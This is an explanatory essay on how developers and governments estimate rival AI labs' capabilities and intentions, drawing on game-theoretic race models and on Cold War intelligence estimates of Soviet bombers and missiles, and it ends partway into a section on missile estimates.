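# How well analysts judge rival AI developers, and what their record means for safety decisions

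## What has to be known about a rival

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, decide how long to test a new system, what safeguards to put around it and when to release it. They often defend a shorter test or a weaker safeguard by saying that a competitor will not wait. That is a judgment about a rival, meaning another developer or country whose progress the decision-maker takes into account. Intelligence agencies have made similar judgments about foreign weapons since the 1940s, and historians can now check many of them.

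Suppose a developer has just finished an AI model, the trained program behind a product like ChatGPT. Its safety team wants three more months to test whether the model will help with cyberattacks or deceive its users. Its managers believe a rival is about two months from releasing an equally good one. Releasing now would be a safety tradeoff, which means accepting less testing, weaker safeguards or an earlier release to keep pace with a rival. If the company waits, it might lose customers and some of its influence over how the technology develops.

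In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model fell short of its safety bar. So competition alone does not determine whether a developer releases a model, even in a crowded market.

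### Four estimates inside one claim

"A rival is close behind" sounds like a single claim. It contains at least four, and they can come apart.

One question is what the rival can do now. Analysts usually answer it with benchmarks, standard sets of test problems used to compare models' scores. This is easier when a model is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), so anyone with enough hardware can run it. But benchmarks cover only the models a rival has let others use, and the managers in the example are worried about one that the rival has not released yet.

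Analysts also need to know what a rival could do with its resources. The scarcest of these is compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run models. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, its running collection of estimates, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth of what the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. A company in that position might match a competitor's model and still lack the chips to serve many customers with it, or to train the next one soon.

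Part of the shortage is deliberate, because the United States applies export controls, which restrict the sale of certain goods to certain countries, to advanced AI chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy one of the best processors from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, could still rent time on one abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule on chips for overseas data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. An October estimate of Chinese compute may therefore be out of date by spring.

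Analysts also have to know what the rival wants. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes American strategy as concentrating on having the most capable models, and China's as putting more weight on spreading cheap, good-enough ones through its economy and abroad. A company that mostly sells inexpensive models to manufacturers may not care much whether its next release comes in March or June.

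The last thing to know about a rival is its constraints, meaning anything that limits what it can or will do. These include chips, money, staff, law, internal politics and rules, and fear of accidents. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, paused the worldwide launch of its video generator Seedance in 2026 after Hollywood studios threatened to sue. OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its internal safety bar. An outsider who looked only at what the two companies had built would have expected both releases to go ahead.

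Any one of these estimates can change the decision about the three months of testing, because the case for releasing now holds only if all four support it. The developer loses almost nothing by running the tests if the rival is nine months behind, has the model but not the chips, or plans three months of testing of its own.

### The developers in late 2026

The American side is fairly easy to describe. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, lists three companies that began as AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and technology giants that also build models, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main competitors for the most capable model, and they mostly don't release their models' weights.

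China has dozens of developers, and many of them publish their weights. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model, LongCat 2.0, in June 2026, and trained it without Nvidia hardware. Gul thinks experienced China watchers keep being surprised partly because they cannot follow every company that might produce the next strong model. A June article in Fortune (2026) adds that tighter capital and scarcer computing power push Chinese firms towards open models and low costs. If so, some of what looks like strategy is a response to these constraints and could change with them.

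### Worst case or probability

A developer can turn the four estimates into a decision in two broad ways. It can make the worst-case assumption and plan as if the rival were as capable, as determined and as careless about safety as the evidence allows. Or it can put a probability on each estimate and work out which decision follows.

American intelligence officers faced this choice early in the Cold War. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former intelligence analyst, writes in a chapter for the CIA that nobody ever directly asked whether policy should prepare for the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one (Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*). Even so, analysts sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case, reasoning that an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only mean preparing more than necessary. Military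 doctrine offered another approach. *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, a paper in the CIA's archive, describes the intelligence officer's job as setting out what the enemy can do and, where the information allows, how likely the enemy is to choose each course.

The difference can be large. Suppose the managers in the example (the numbers are invented) put 70% on the rival's model being good enough to matter. Given that, they put 60% on the rival having the chips and money to launch within three months; given both, 50% on it wanting to launch that soon; and given all three, 80% on no law, official or internal quarrel getting in the way. The chance that the rival launches in time is then

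0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. None of the four guesses is reassuring taken alone. A manager who assumes the worst on each of them treats the launch as more or less certain. One chance in six may still be a reason to hurry, if coming second would be bad enough, but the managers would at least know how likely the event was that they were giving up the tests to guard against.

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China through 2025 shows the same spread within a single quantity. It ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, measured in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, with a median of 660,000. Planning for the top of that range means planning for well over twice the median.

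People can make up probabilities. A manager who wants to release can raise each of the four numbers a little and produce a respectable-looking case, and a manager who wants to wait can lower each a little. The worst-case assumption is at least openly pessimistic, but it ignores how a rival responds to what others do. Garthoff thinks Cold War analysts almost never noticed this fault. They treated Soviet plans and forces as fixed, when those plans partly responded to what the United States did. Similarly, a developer that skips its tests because it expects a rival to skip them gives that rival a new reason to do so.

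### Why capability is easier to see than intention

Anyone with the hardware can test an open-weight model, and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Analysts have nothing comparable to examine when they judge a rival's plans.

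Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist, gives the strong version of this view in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He argues that only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they want to keep them secret and can lie if pressed. Aggressive states have reason to look peaceful, and peaceful states sometimes have reason to look aggressive to deter attackers. Even a correct judgment becomes outdated, because leaders are replaced or change their minds. Rosato concludes that great powers can never be confident about one another's intentions. His argument is about states and war, and it applies only partly to companies. Companies have to recruit, for instance, and their job advertisements reveal information about them. Analysts at Epoch AI read more than 1,600 advertisements from six Chinese developers to learn what those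 firms lack and what they hope to build.

The argument is disputed for states too, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, replied to Rosato on whether great powers can discern intentions. A common view is that observers should ignore talk and watch for actions that require a sacrifice, since a hostile actor can make a friendly speech as easily as a well-meaning one. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both the American and Chinese governments have voiced concern about AI risks. By that standard, their statements are weak evidence about what either will do. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence, because the company gives something up.

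Real observers probably don't reason like this. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), which examines how British officials read Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations read the Soviet Union. She found that political leaders tended to rely on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies inferred intentions from what they knew best, the adversary's stock of weapons. Observers of AI could easily make a similar inference, from "their model scores nearly as well as ours" to "they are racing us". Analysts have also filled gaps in their knowledge of a rival by assuming it reasons as they do, an error known as mirror-imaging. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) blames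 that habit for much of what early American analysts got wrong about Soviet decisions.

Even the things that are easier to see about a rival can be hard to see. JPMorganChase points out that neither governments nor companies have much incentive to disclose their progress or their constraints. The engineer Missy Cummings has warned that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that other countries may then spend heavily chasing something that does not exist. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discusses that warning.

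### Two ways to be wrong

A developer overestimates a rival when the rival is further behind, poorer, less determined or more tightly constrained than the developer believes. In the example, the company then gives up three months of tests for no benefit, and if the tests would have caught a dangerous flaw, its users are exposed to it. The atomic bomb is the best-known case of hurrying to beat a rival that was not really competing. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build one feared that Germany would get there first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 because advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and the war needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project cost 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product in 1944, and secrets stolen from it helped the Soviet Union build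 its own bomb sooner.

Underestimating a rival causes different problems. A developer can finish its tests and find that the rival has taken its customers, or a government can find that an adversary has a capability it has prepared no defence against. JPMorganChase argues that the belief that China could imitate but not innovate had given some American policymakers and companies a false sense of security, until DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was another surprise in 2026. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model so near the American best for at least another six months, according to a July report in Fortune (2026). Six months matters a good deal for safety because some recent models are very good at finding weaknesses in software. People who believe they have a year to repair their systems before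 others get such a model will plan badly if they have half that.

Analysts can also make both errors at once. According to Garthoff, American agencies in the early 1950s counted far too few Soviet soldiers and too many Soviet nuclear weapons. An analyst could likewise underestimate how good a Chinese company's models are and overestimate how recklessly it means to use them. Asking whether analysts "overestimate China" is therefore not very useful without specifying which of the four estimates is meant.

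### What counts as evidence

Checking whether analysts judge rivals well requires a dated estimate, a fact that came to light later, and some record of the reasoning. The date keeps people from remembering their forecasts as better than they were. The estimate must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. The claim that China is "about six months behind" does not specify which tasks or whose measure, so almost any outcome would fit it.

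American intelligence on Cuba meets all three conditions. On 19 September 1962, the US intelligence agencies issued a special estimate on the Soviet military build-up there, but they missed the coming deployment of offensive missiles. Within a month, reconnaissance photographs showed the missile sites. Sherman Kent, who led the board that drafted the estimate, later reviewed how it had gone wrong in a secret article, now declassified (Kent 1964, *A Crucial Estimate Relived*).

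The record of an analyst's reasoning matters because an estimate can be sensible and still turn out wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for example, argues that American scientists were right to press ahead with the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. An analyst can also be right by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing the reasoning.

Estimates of a rival's progress can also prompt actions that change that progress. If a government cuts off a rival's chips because it fears the rival is catching up, and the rival then falls behind, analysts cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the fear was mistaken or the controls worked.

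Judgments about a rival's intentions often can't be checked later, because what the rival intended remains unknown. Even with all those documents, Yarhi-Milo declined to say whether the observers had been right, because that would have required establishing what the Nazi and Soviet leaders truly intended. AI developers' private deliberations are mostly still closed, so nearly all the forecasts about developers that can be scored today are about models, chips and release dates.

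## What game models say about beliefs and risk

Outsiders cannot watch a rival company decide how many tests to skip. But economists and political scientists can use game models to work out what a developer would sensibly do if it held a given belief about its rival, and how dangerous the result would be. A game model is a simplified contest in which each player picks the action that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The relevant contests here are races, in which each side speeds up because it believes that finishing second would be very bad for it.

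In the models, better information about a rival makes only some kinds of race safer, even though it would seem to help by preventing needless panic.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Much later work builds on this model. Two teams are enough to show how it works.

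Each team has a capability, c, which represents its skill and resources and is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and a ceiling μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins and builds its AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The loser's safety level doesn't affect these probabilities because only the winner's AI is switched on.

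A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is "enmity": a team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Precautions can set a team back by at most one point in the race, so capability mostly decides the outcome when the ceiling μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is small.

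When μ = 2, e = 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team has an even chance of winning. Reducing safety slightly raises that chance slightly, but it also adds risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. At these settings the added risk is never worth taking, so both teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. If the rival puts half its capability into safety, the rival's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a team with capability c and safety s wins with probability c − s. Its expected payoff is s × (c − s), which is largest when s = c/2. In the equilibrium, therefore, each team puts half its capability into safety, because that is its best choice when the other does the same.

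If both teams' capabilities are public, the trailing team will drop all its precautions whenever that could win the race, because at e = 1 it considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. The leader has to stay ahead of a rival with no precautions, so its safety level can be no higher than its lead.

In one example, Team A has a capability of 1.6 and Team B has 1.4. When each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.7. A wins with a score (capability minus safety) of 0.8 to B's 0.7, and the chance of disaster is 20%. When each knows both capabilities, A sees that its lead is only 0.2 and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. If B's capability is 0.6 instead, A's lead is 1.0. A can then be completely safe if it knows B's capability, but would still run the 20% risk if it didn't.

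### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Accurate information about a rival can therefore reassure a leader or alarm it, depending on what the leader learns. At these settings, public knowledge makes the race safer when the weaker team has less than half the leader's capability, and more dangerous when it has more than half. The two cases are equally common, but the average risk still rises from 33% to 42% because safety cannot go above 1. A leader that learns it is ahead by 1.5 can be no safer than one ahead by 1.0, so some good news adds no safety, whereas bad news always reduces it.

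Armstrong and colleagues explain that when teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams take risks. Because the most capable team always wins, a team that takes risks can win only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a close second team is enough to make the race dangerous. If capabilities vary widely, this is much more common than every team being weak.

The result depends on the settings, as their formulas show for two teams:

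| Settings | No capability known | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

*Average chance of disaster*

When enmity is milder and the ceiling on capability is low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The paper's text allows for this exception, but its summary states only that more knowledge means more danger. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every case. The paper describes AI research in 2013 as close to that condition, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 constantly test their models on shared benchmarks, so the cases of private and public knowledge matter more now.

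The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. The team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Teams choose once, simultaneously, and cannot make agreements. They all know the ceiling μ and one another's enmity. A team may lack information about its rival, but it never has wrong information.

That last assumption rules out misjudged rivals, but it is easy to relax in the example with public capabilities. Even in this very simple race, overestimating and underestimating a rival can both be dangerous. Suppose A, with a capability of 1.6, believes B is at 1.5 when B is really at 0.6. A cuts its safety level to 0.1 and runs a 90% chance of disaster in a race it could have won in complete safety. If A instead believes B is at 0.6 when B is really at 1.4, A chooses complete safety and scores 0.6. B expects A to have judged it correctly, so it drops its precautions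 and scores 1.4. B wins, and disaster is certain. Had B known about A's mistake, it could have kept a safety level of almost 0.8 and still won.

### Races that luck can decide

Real research depends partly on luck, and a slightly weaker laboratory sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this to the model. Two states choose safety levels as before, but a lead in the score now only improves the odds. How much it improves them depends on a number m, the "decisiveness" of the race:

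chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the scores and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race turns back into the one Armstrong and his co-authors described.

The disaster risk generally rises with decisiveness, since states have little reason to sacrifice safety for a lead that hardly matters. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In the main worked case (μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9), public knowledge is safer when decisiveness, m, is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When m is high, small leads matter a lot, so two states that discover they are level will cut precautions to get ahead. When m is low, luck matters more and they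 gain little by doing so. The larger danger then comes from weak states that gamble in secret and sometimes win, and public knowledge discourages them by showing how far behind they are.

In a related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the weaker side's behaviour also depends on hostility and on the size of the gap. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the weaker side is not very capable, it waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology.

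Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it is hard to measure how decisive a race is, and suggest looking at how confident the participants sound. Early in the atomic bomb's history, estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb, and American scientists were keeping their results secret. By this measure, the AI race has probably become more decisive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that experts' forecasts of when AI will match people at most mental work have rapidly moved earlier, and that many researchers now expect it within ten years. If so, the conditions under which openness lowers the risk may be disappearing.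 Exaggerated confidence about progress would have the same effect, because players respond to how decisive they believe the race is.

The historical cases in the paper are less persuasive than the mathematics. The paper sorts four cases by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap was large. The Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which turned out to be close behind, hurried its own into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no regional race. Each case fits its category, but the cases were chosen to illustrate the model, and four are too few to test it. The fit is especially loose for the American missile build-up after 1957, which the paper treats as a race in which the laggard lacked information. American estimates of Soviet missiles were in fact far too high.

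In one extension of the basic model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Each side then gets less benefit from its own precautions and takes fewer of them, so the race becomes more dangerous whatever the players know. This version seems closer to AI than the basic one, because several AI companies release powerful models every year and any of those models could do harm.

Developers also choose what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, others can repair their defences, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Advanced laboratories lose the most when this happens, so they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but for some parameter values it also makes each warning more likely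 to provoke a rival. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of a shared accident, however, the warnings it chooses to give reduce the risk overall.

The case behind this model is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Better evidence of this kind of influence comes from mathematics, where OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem, within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough.

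### When a belief about the rival changes the decision

In the models discussed so far, the players are uncertain about capability. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) concentrate on what a rival will choose to do. In their model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each country follows either a baseline path or an accelerated one with less attention to risk.

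The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than a half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the harm from a less safe AGI. Accelerating while the rival does not therefore brings an expected gain of

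g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B),

and everything turns on whether g is larger than c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, so that g is 1.2. If c is 1, each country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, and both end up with 6 when they could have had 7 by staying on the baseline. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If c is 2, a country still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates, but it does better to stay on the baseline if its rival stays there too. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, in which both countries accelerate or both stay on the baseline. Their expectations of each other decide which one they reach.

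An intelligence estimate can change a country's decision in the coordination game, but not in the one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a country accelerates even if its analysts are certain that the rival won't. In the coordination game, RAND's payoffs imply that a country should stay on the baseline as long as it puts the chance of its rival accelerating below 1 − g/c, which is 40% with the numbers above. If analysts report 60% when the true figure is 20%, the country will accelerate and start a race that neither country wanted.

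Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know the payoffs and see the risks in the same way, so they do not compare the effects of better and worse information. They list incomplete information and differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out. They do say that ways of verifying a rival's restraint make cooperation easier to sustain. Verification matters even more when the countries choose repeatedly, because a threat to punish cheating works only if someone can detect the cheating.

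Researchers disagree about which game describes AI competition. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. States that care most about survival should then prefer joint restraint, provided each can believe the other will hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the game changes with the states' positions and fears. In its model, racing is the only stable outcome when the two states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. If they rate the catastrophe as bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, the outcome may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, but the model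 also gives opponents of a ban an argument, because its outcome depends on how bad each state believes the catastrophe would be, which the model cannot determine.

### Frightened rivals and greedy ones

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the underlying problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), before it was applied to AI. In his spiral model, two states mainly want safety but arm because they fear each other. Each takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility, so threats make matters worse. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand. Firmness restrains it, but it sees concessions as weakness and responds with more demands. People who favour the spiral model tend to cite the outbreak of war in 1914, while those who favour the deterrence model tend to cite the appeasement of Germany in the 1930s.

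The spiral comes from the security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself make the other feel threatened and respond in kind. Abraham and colleagues observe that the problem is worst when offensive and defensive preparations look the same. A cluster of AI chips, for example, looks the same whether its owner wants to dominate an industry or fears being shut out of it.

A rival that accelerates therefore fits both models. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is equally likely to be greedy or merely frightened. A greedy rival would certainly accelerate, and a frightened one would do so 80% of the time. If the rival accelerates, the analyst should raise the probability that it is greedy from 50% to only about 56%, which is too small a change to justify announcing that the rival has "shown its intentions."

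Racing to catch up can be part of a cooperative arrangement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI. Under its "pacing" rule, the trailing firm always races, while the leader moves a chosen distance ahead of known safety measures and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. An observer who saw only the trailing firm might easily mistake it for an aggressor.

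According to Garthoff, American analysts treated Soviet military programmes as mainly offensive for more than a decade. They could not say plainly until the late 1950s and early 1960s that Soviet leaders also had defensive reasons for building weapons. Analysts returned to the offensive reading in the late 1970s, as Soviet long-range nuclear forces grew.

A rival's response to restraint would tell a developer more about its motives than its response to pressure. A rival racing out of fear should slow down when its competitor visibly does, while one racing out of greed should try to get ahead. But the developer has to slow down first to run this test, and it would lose significant ground if the rival turned out to be greedy.

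### The insurance argument

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to assume the worst. Garthoff reports that American intelligence officers defended this practice by treating an overestimate as mere "over insurance". Few people would call a household foolish for buying fire insurance, even if it never has a fire and the premiums are wasted.

A table of losses shows when this reasoning works. The numbers are again invented, and 100 stands for the loss from facing a strong rival unprepared.

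| Decision | Rival is as strong as feared | Rival is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the likelier case | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare for the worst by spending money | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare for the worst by cutting safety tests | 35 | 35 |

In the Cold War officers' case, preparing for a strong rival means spending money. If an unprepared defeat is a loss of 100, and preparing costs 10 whether or not the rival is strong, then preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a strong rival is above 10%. Preparing by cutting tests takes the same 10 in effort and disruption, but it also adds a 5% chance of an accident five times as bad as the defeat, which is an expected loss of 25. It is worthwhile only if the chance of a strong rival is above 35%. The managers in the earlier example put the chance of their rival launching in time at about one in six. At that probability, they should prepare if it takes only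 money, but not if it means cutting tests.

The worst-case assumption leads to the wrong decision if the accident is bad enough. If the accident is twenty times as bad as defeat, a 5% chance of it means an expected loss of 100, and cutting the tests would be a mistake even if the managers were certain that the rival was strong.

A reckless rival may cause the accident anyway, which favours haste, because a careful developer would then give up its market and gain no safety. RAND's payoffs reflect this possibility, since the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Putting that into the table lowers the threshold for cutting tests from 35% to 28%, still well above one in six. The threshold would fall much further if most of the danger came from accidents that a strong rival was going to cause in any case. The argument for hurrying because of a rival therefore depends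 partly on whether each hurried release adds its own danger.

The comparison with insurance also fails because rivals react, whereas buying a policy does not make a house more likely to burn. American estimates shaped American forces, those forces influenced what the Soviet Union built, and analysts counted the result as part of the threat in their next estimate. Garthoff thinks analysts missed this loop partly because they saw Soviet aims as offensive, and a state bent on attack would follow its own plans regardless of what others did.

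The same loop can occur between two developers. Suppose that cutting tests raises the chance that the rival also rushes from one in six to one in two, and that the rival's rushed release carries the same 5% chance of an accident. That adds about 8 to the expected loss from cutting tests, for a total of 43. If the rival does rush, the developer's analysts will conclude that they were right about it, even though their own developer's decision may have caused the rush.

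Worst-case estimates are also hard to disprove because an enemy that does not attack may still have been able to. Between 1946 and 1952, American agencies repeatedly assessed what the Soviet Union could do in an attack, usually one and a half to two years in the future, and they moved the date forward as the years passed. The analysts therefore got little correction from events.

### What the models cannot show

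A developer can't learn what a real rival believes from any of these models. Users have to supply the enmity, the decisiveness of the race, the value of winning and the harm from an accident, which are much the same things people disagree about when they argue over whether to slow down. Roussel and colleagues, for example, used surveys of researchers to set the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 15%. A government that thinks the chance is 1% would be playing a different game and could rationally race.

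The models also simplify public information by assuming that both players see the same two numbers and agree on the gap between them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could study the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead. More openness would not necessarily give them the shared knowledge that the models assume.

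The models also disagree about which mistakes prolong a race. In the two-team example, a leader became reckless because it overestimated how close its rival was. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that choose when to stop advancing a technology that might end in disaster for all of them. When the firms can observe each other perfectly and each knows the other is rational, competition can push them no further than the point where a firm would stop if it kept believing, wrongly, that its rival was about to quit. In this model, underestimating a rival's persistence prolongs the race, because a firm carries on when it expects to have the profits to itself.

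Experiments can at least show how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also added to a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than people facing 60%, and that attitudes to risk would explain the choices, but neither prediction held up.

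In a later analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the round before. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but that effect was less certain and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. The patterns fit the spiral model, in which each side's risk-taking leads the other to take more risks. But the participants could see exactly what their opponents had just done, whereas an AI developer often has to guess.

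## Soviet forces: the estimates against the later count

American analysts recorded their judgments of Soviet forces mainly in a long series of National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgments, with dissents in footnotes. Garthoff compares many of these estimates with later counts. The table combines his comparisons with launcher counts for 1960 to 1963 from a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. An ICBM, or intercontinental ballistic missile, has the range to hit the United States from Soviet territory.

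| Date of estimate | Subject | Estimate | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Tanker aircraft by 1959 | 850 | about 70 at most |
| 1954–57 | Medium jet bombers by 1958 | about 700 | over 1,400 by 1960 |
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | about 150, plus some 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | ICBMs possible between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 500 | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
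| September 1961 | ICBM launchers at that time | 10–25 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | ICBM launchers in mid-1963 | 75–125 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Medium-range missile launchers from 1962–63 | 350–450 | 709 in mid-1964 |
| October 1964 | ICBM launchers in mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | ICBM launchers in mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |

The best-known errors are the overestimates of heavy bombers and early ICBMs. But analysts also expected only half as many medium bombers as the Soviet Union built, and in the mid-1960s they underestimated the number of ICBMs too.

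### The bomber gap

At an air display in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new Bison heavy bombers flying past in three groups. US Air Force analysts assumed that about twice that number existed. They worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory from wartime German photographs, then assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that a second factory would open later. On those assumptions, the Soviet Union could have some 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s.

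The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account of the period Bird and Bird also reprint, thinks one more assumption supported the calculation. Analysts believed that the Soviet Union meant to attack a long list of American targets. American studies suggested that this would take about 500 bombers, so a production forecast of 500 looked right.

CIA economists found the flaw by reading the numbers on the aircraft's tails. They saw Bisons with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building the planes in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. If so, the factory was not running at full capacity, and the 28 aircraft over Moscow may have been the whole fleet. Photographs from the U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, also helped lower the estimate by 1958. The NIE of February 1960, published in the State Department's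 *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, gave 135 heavy bombers for that summer and 150 for the next, which is close to Garthoff's figure.

The tanker forecast had a different cause. American bombers refuelled in the air to reach distant targets, so analysts expected the Soviet air force to buy hundreds of tankers, although in 1954 it had no experience of aerial refuelling. Garthoff says the analysts projected American priorities onto Soviet planners. The same mirror-imaging made them expect too few medium bombers. American officials considered Europe and Asia "peripheral" to a nuclear war, but American and allied bases there were close to Soviet borders, and Soviet leaders built bombers to strike them.

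### Where the 500 missiles came from

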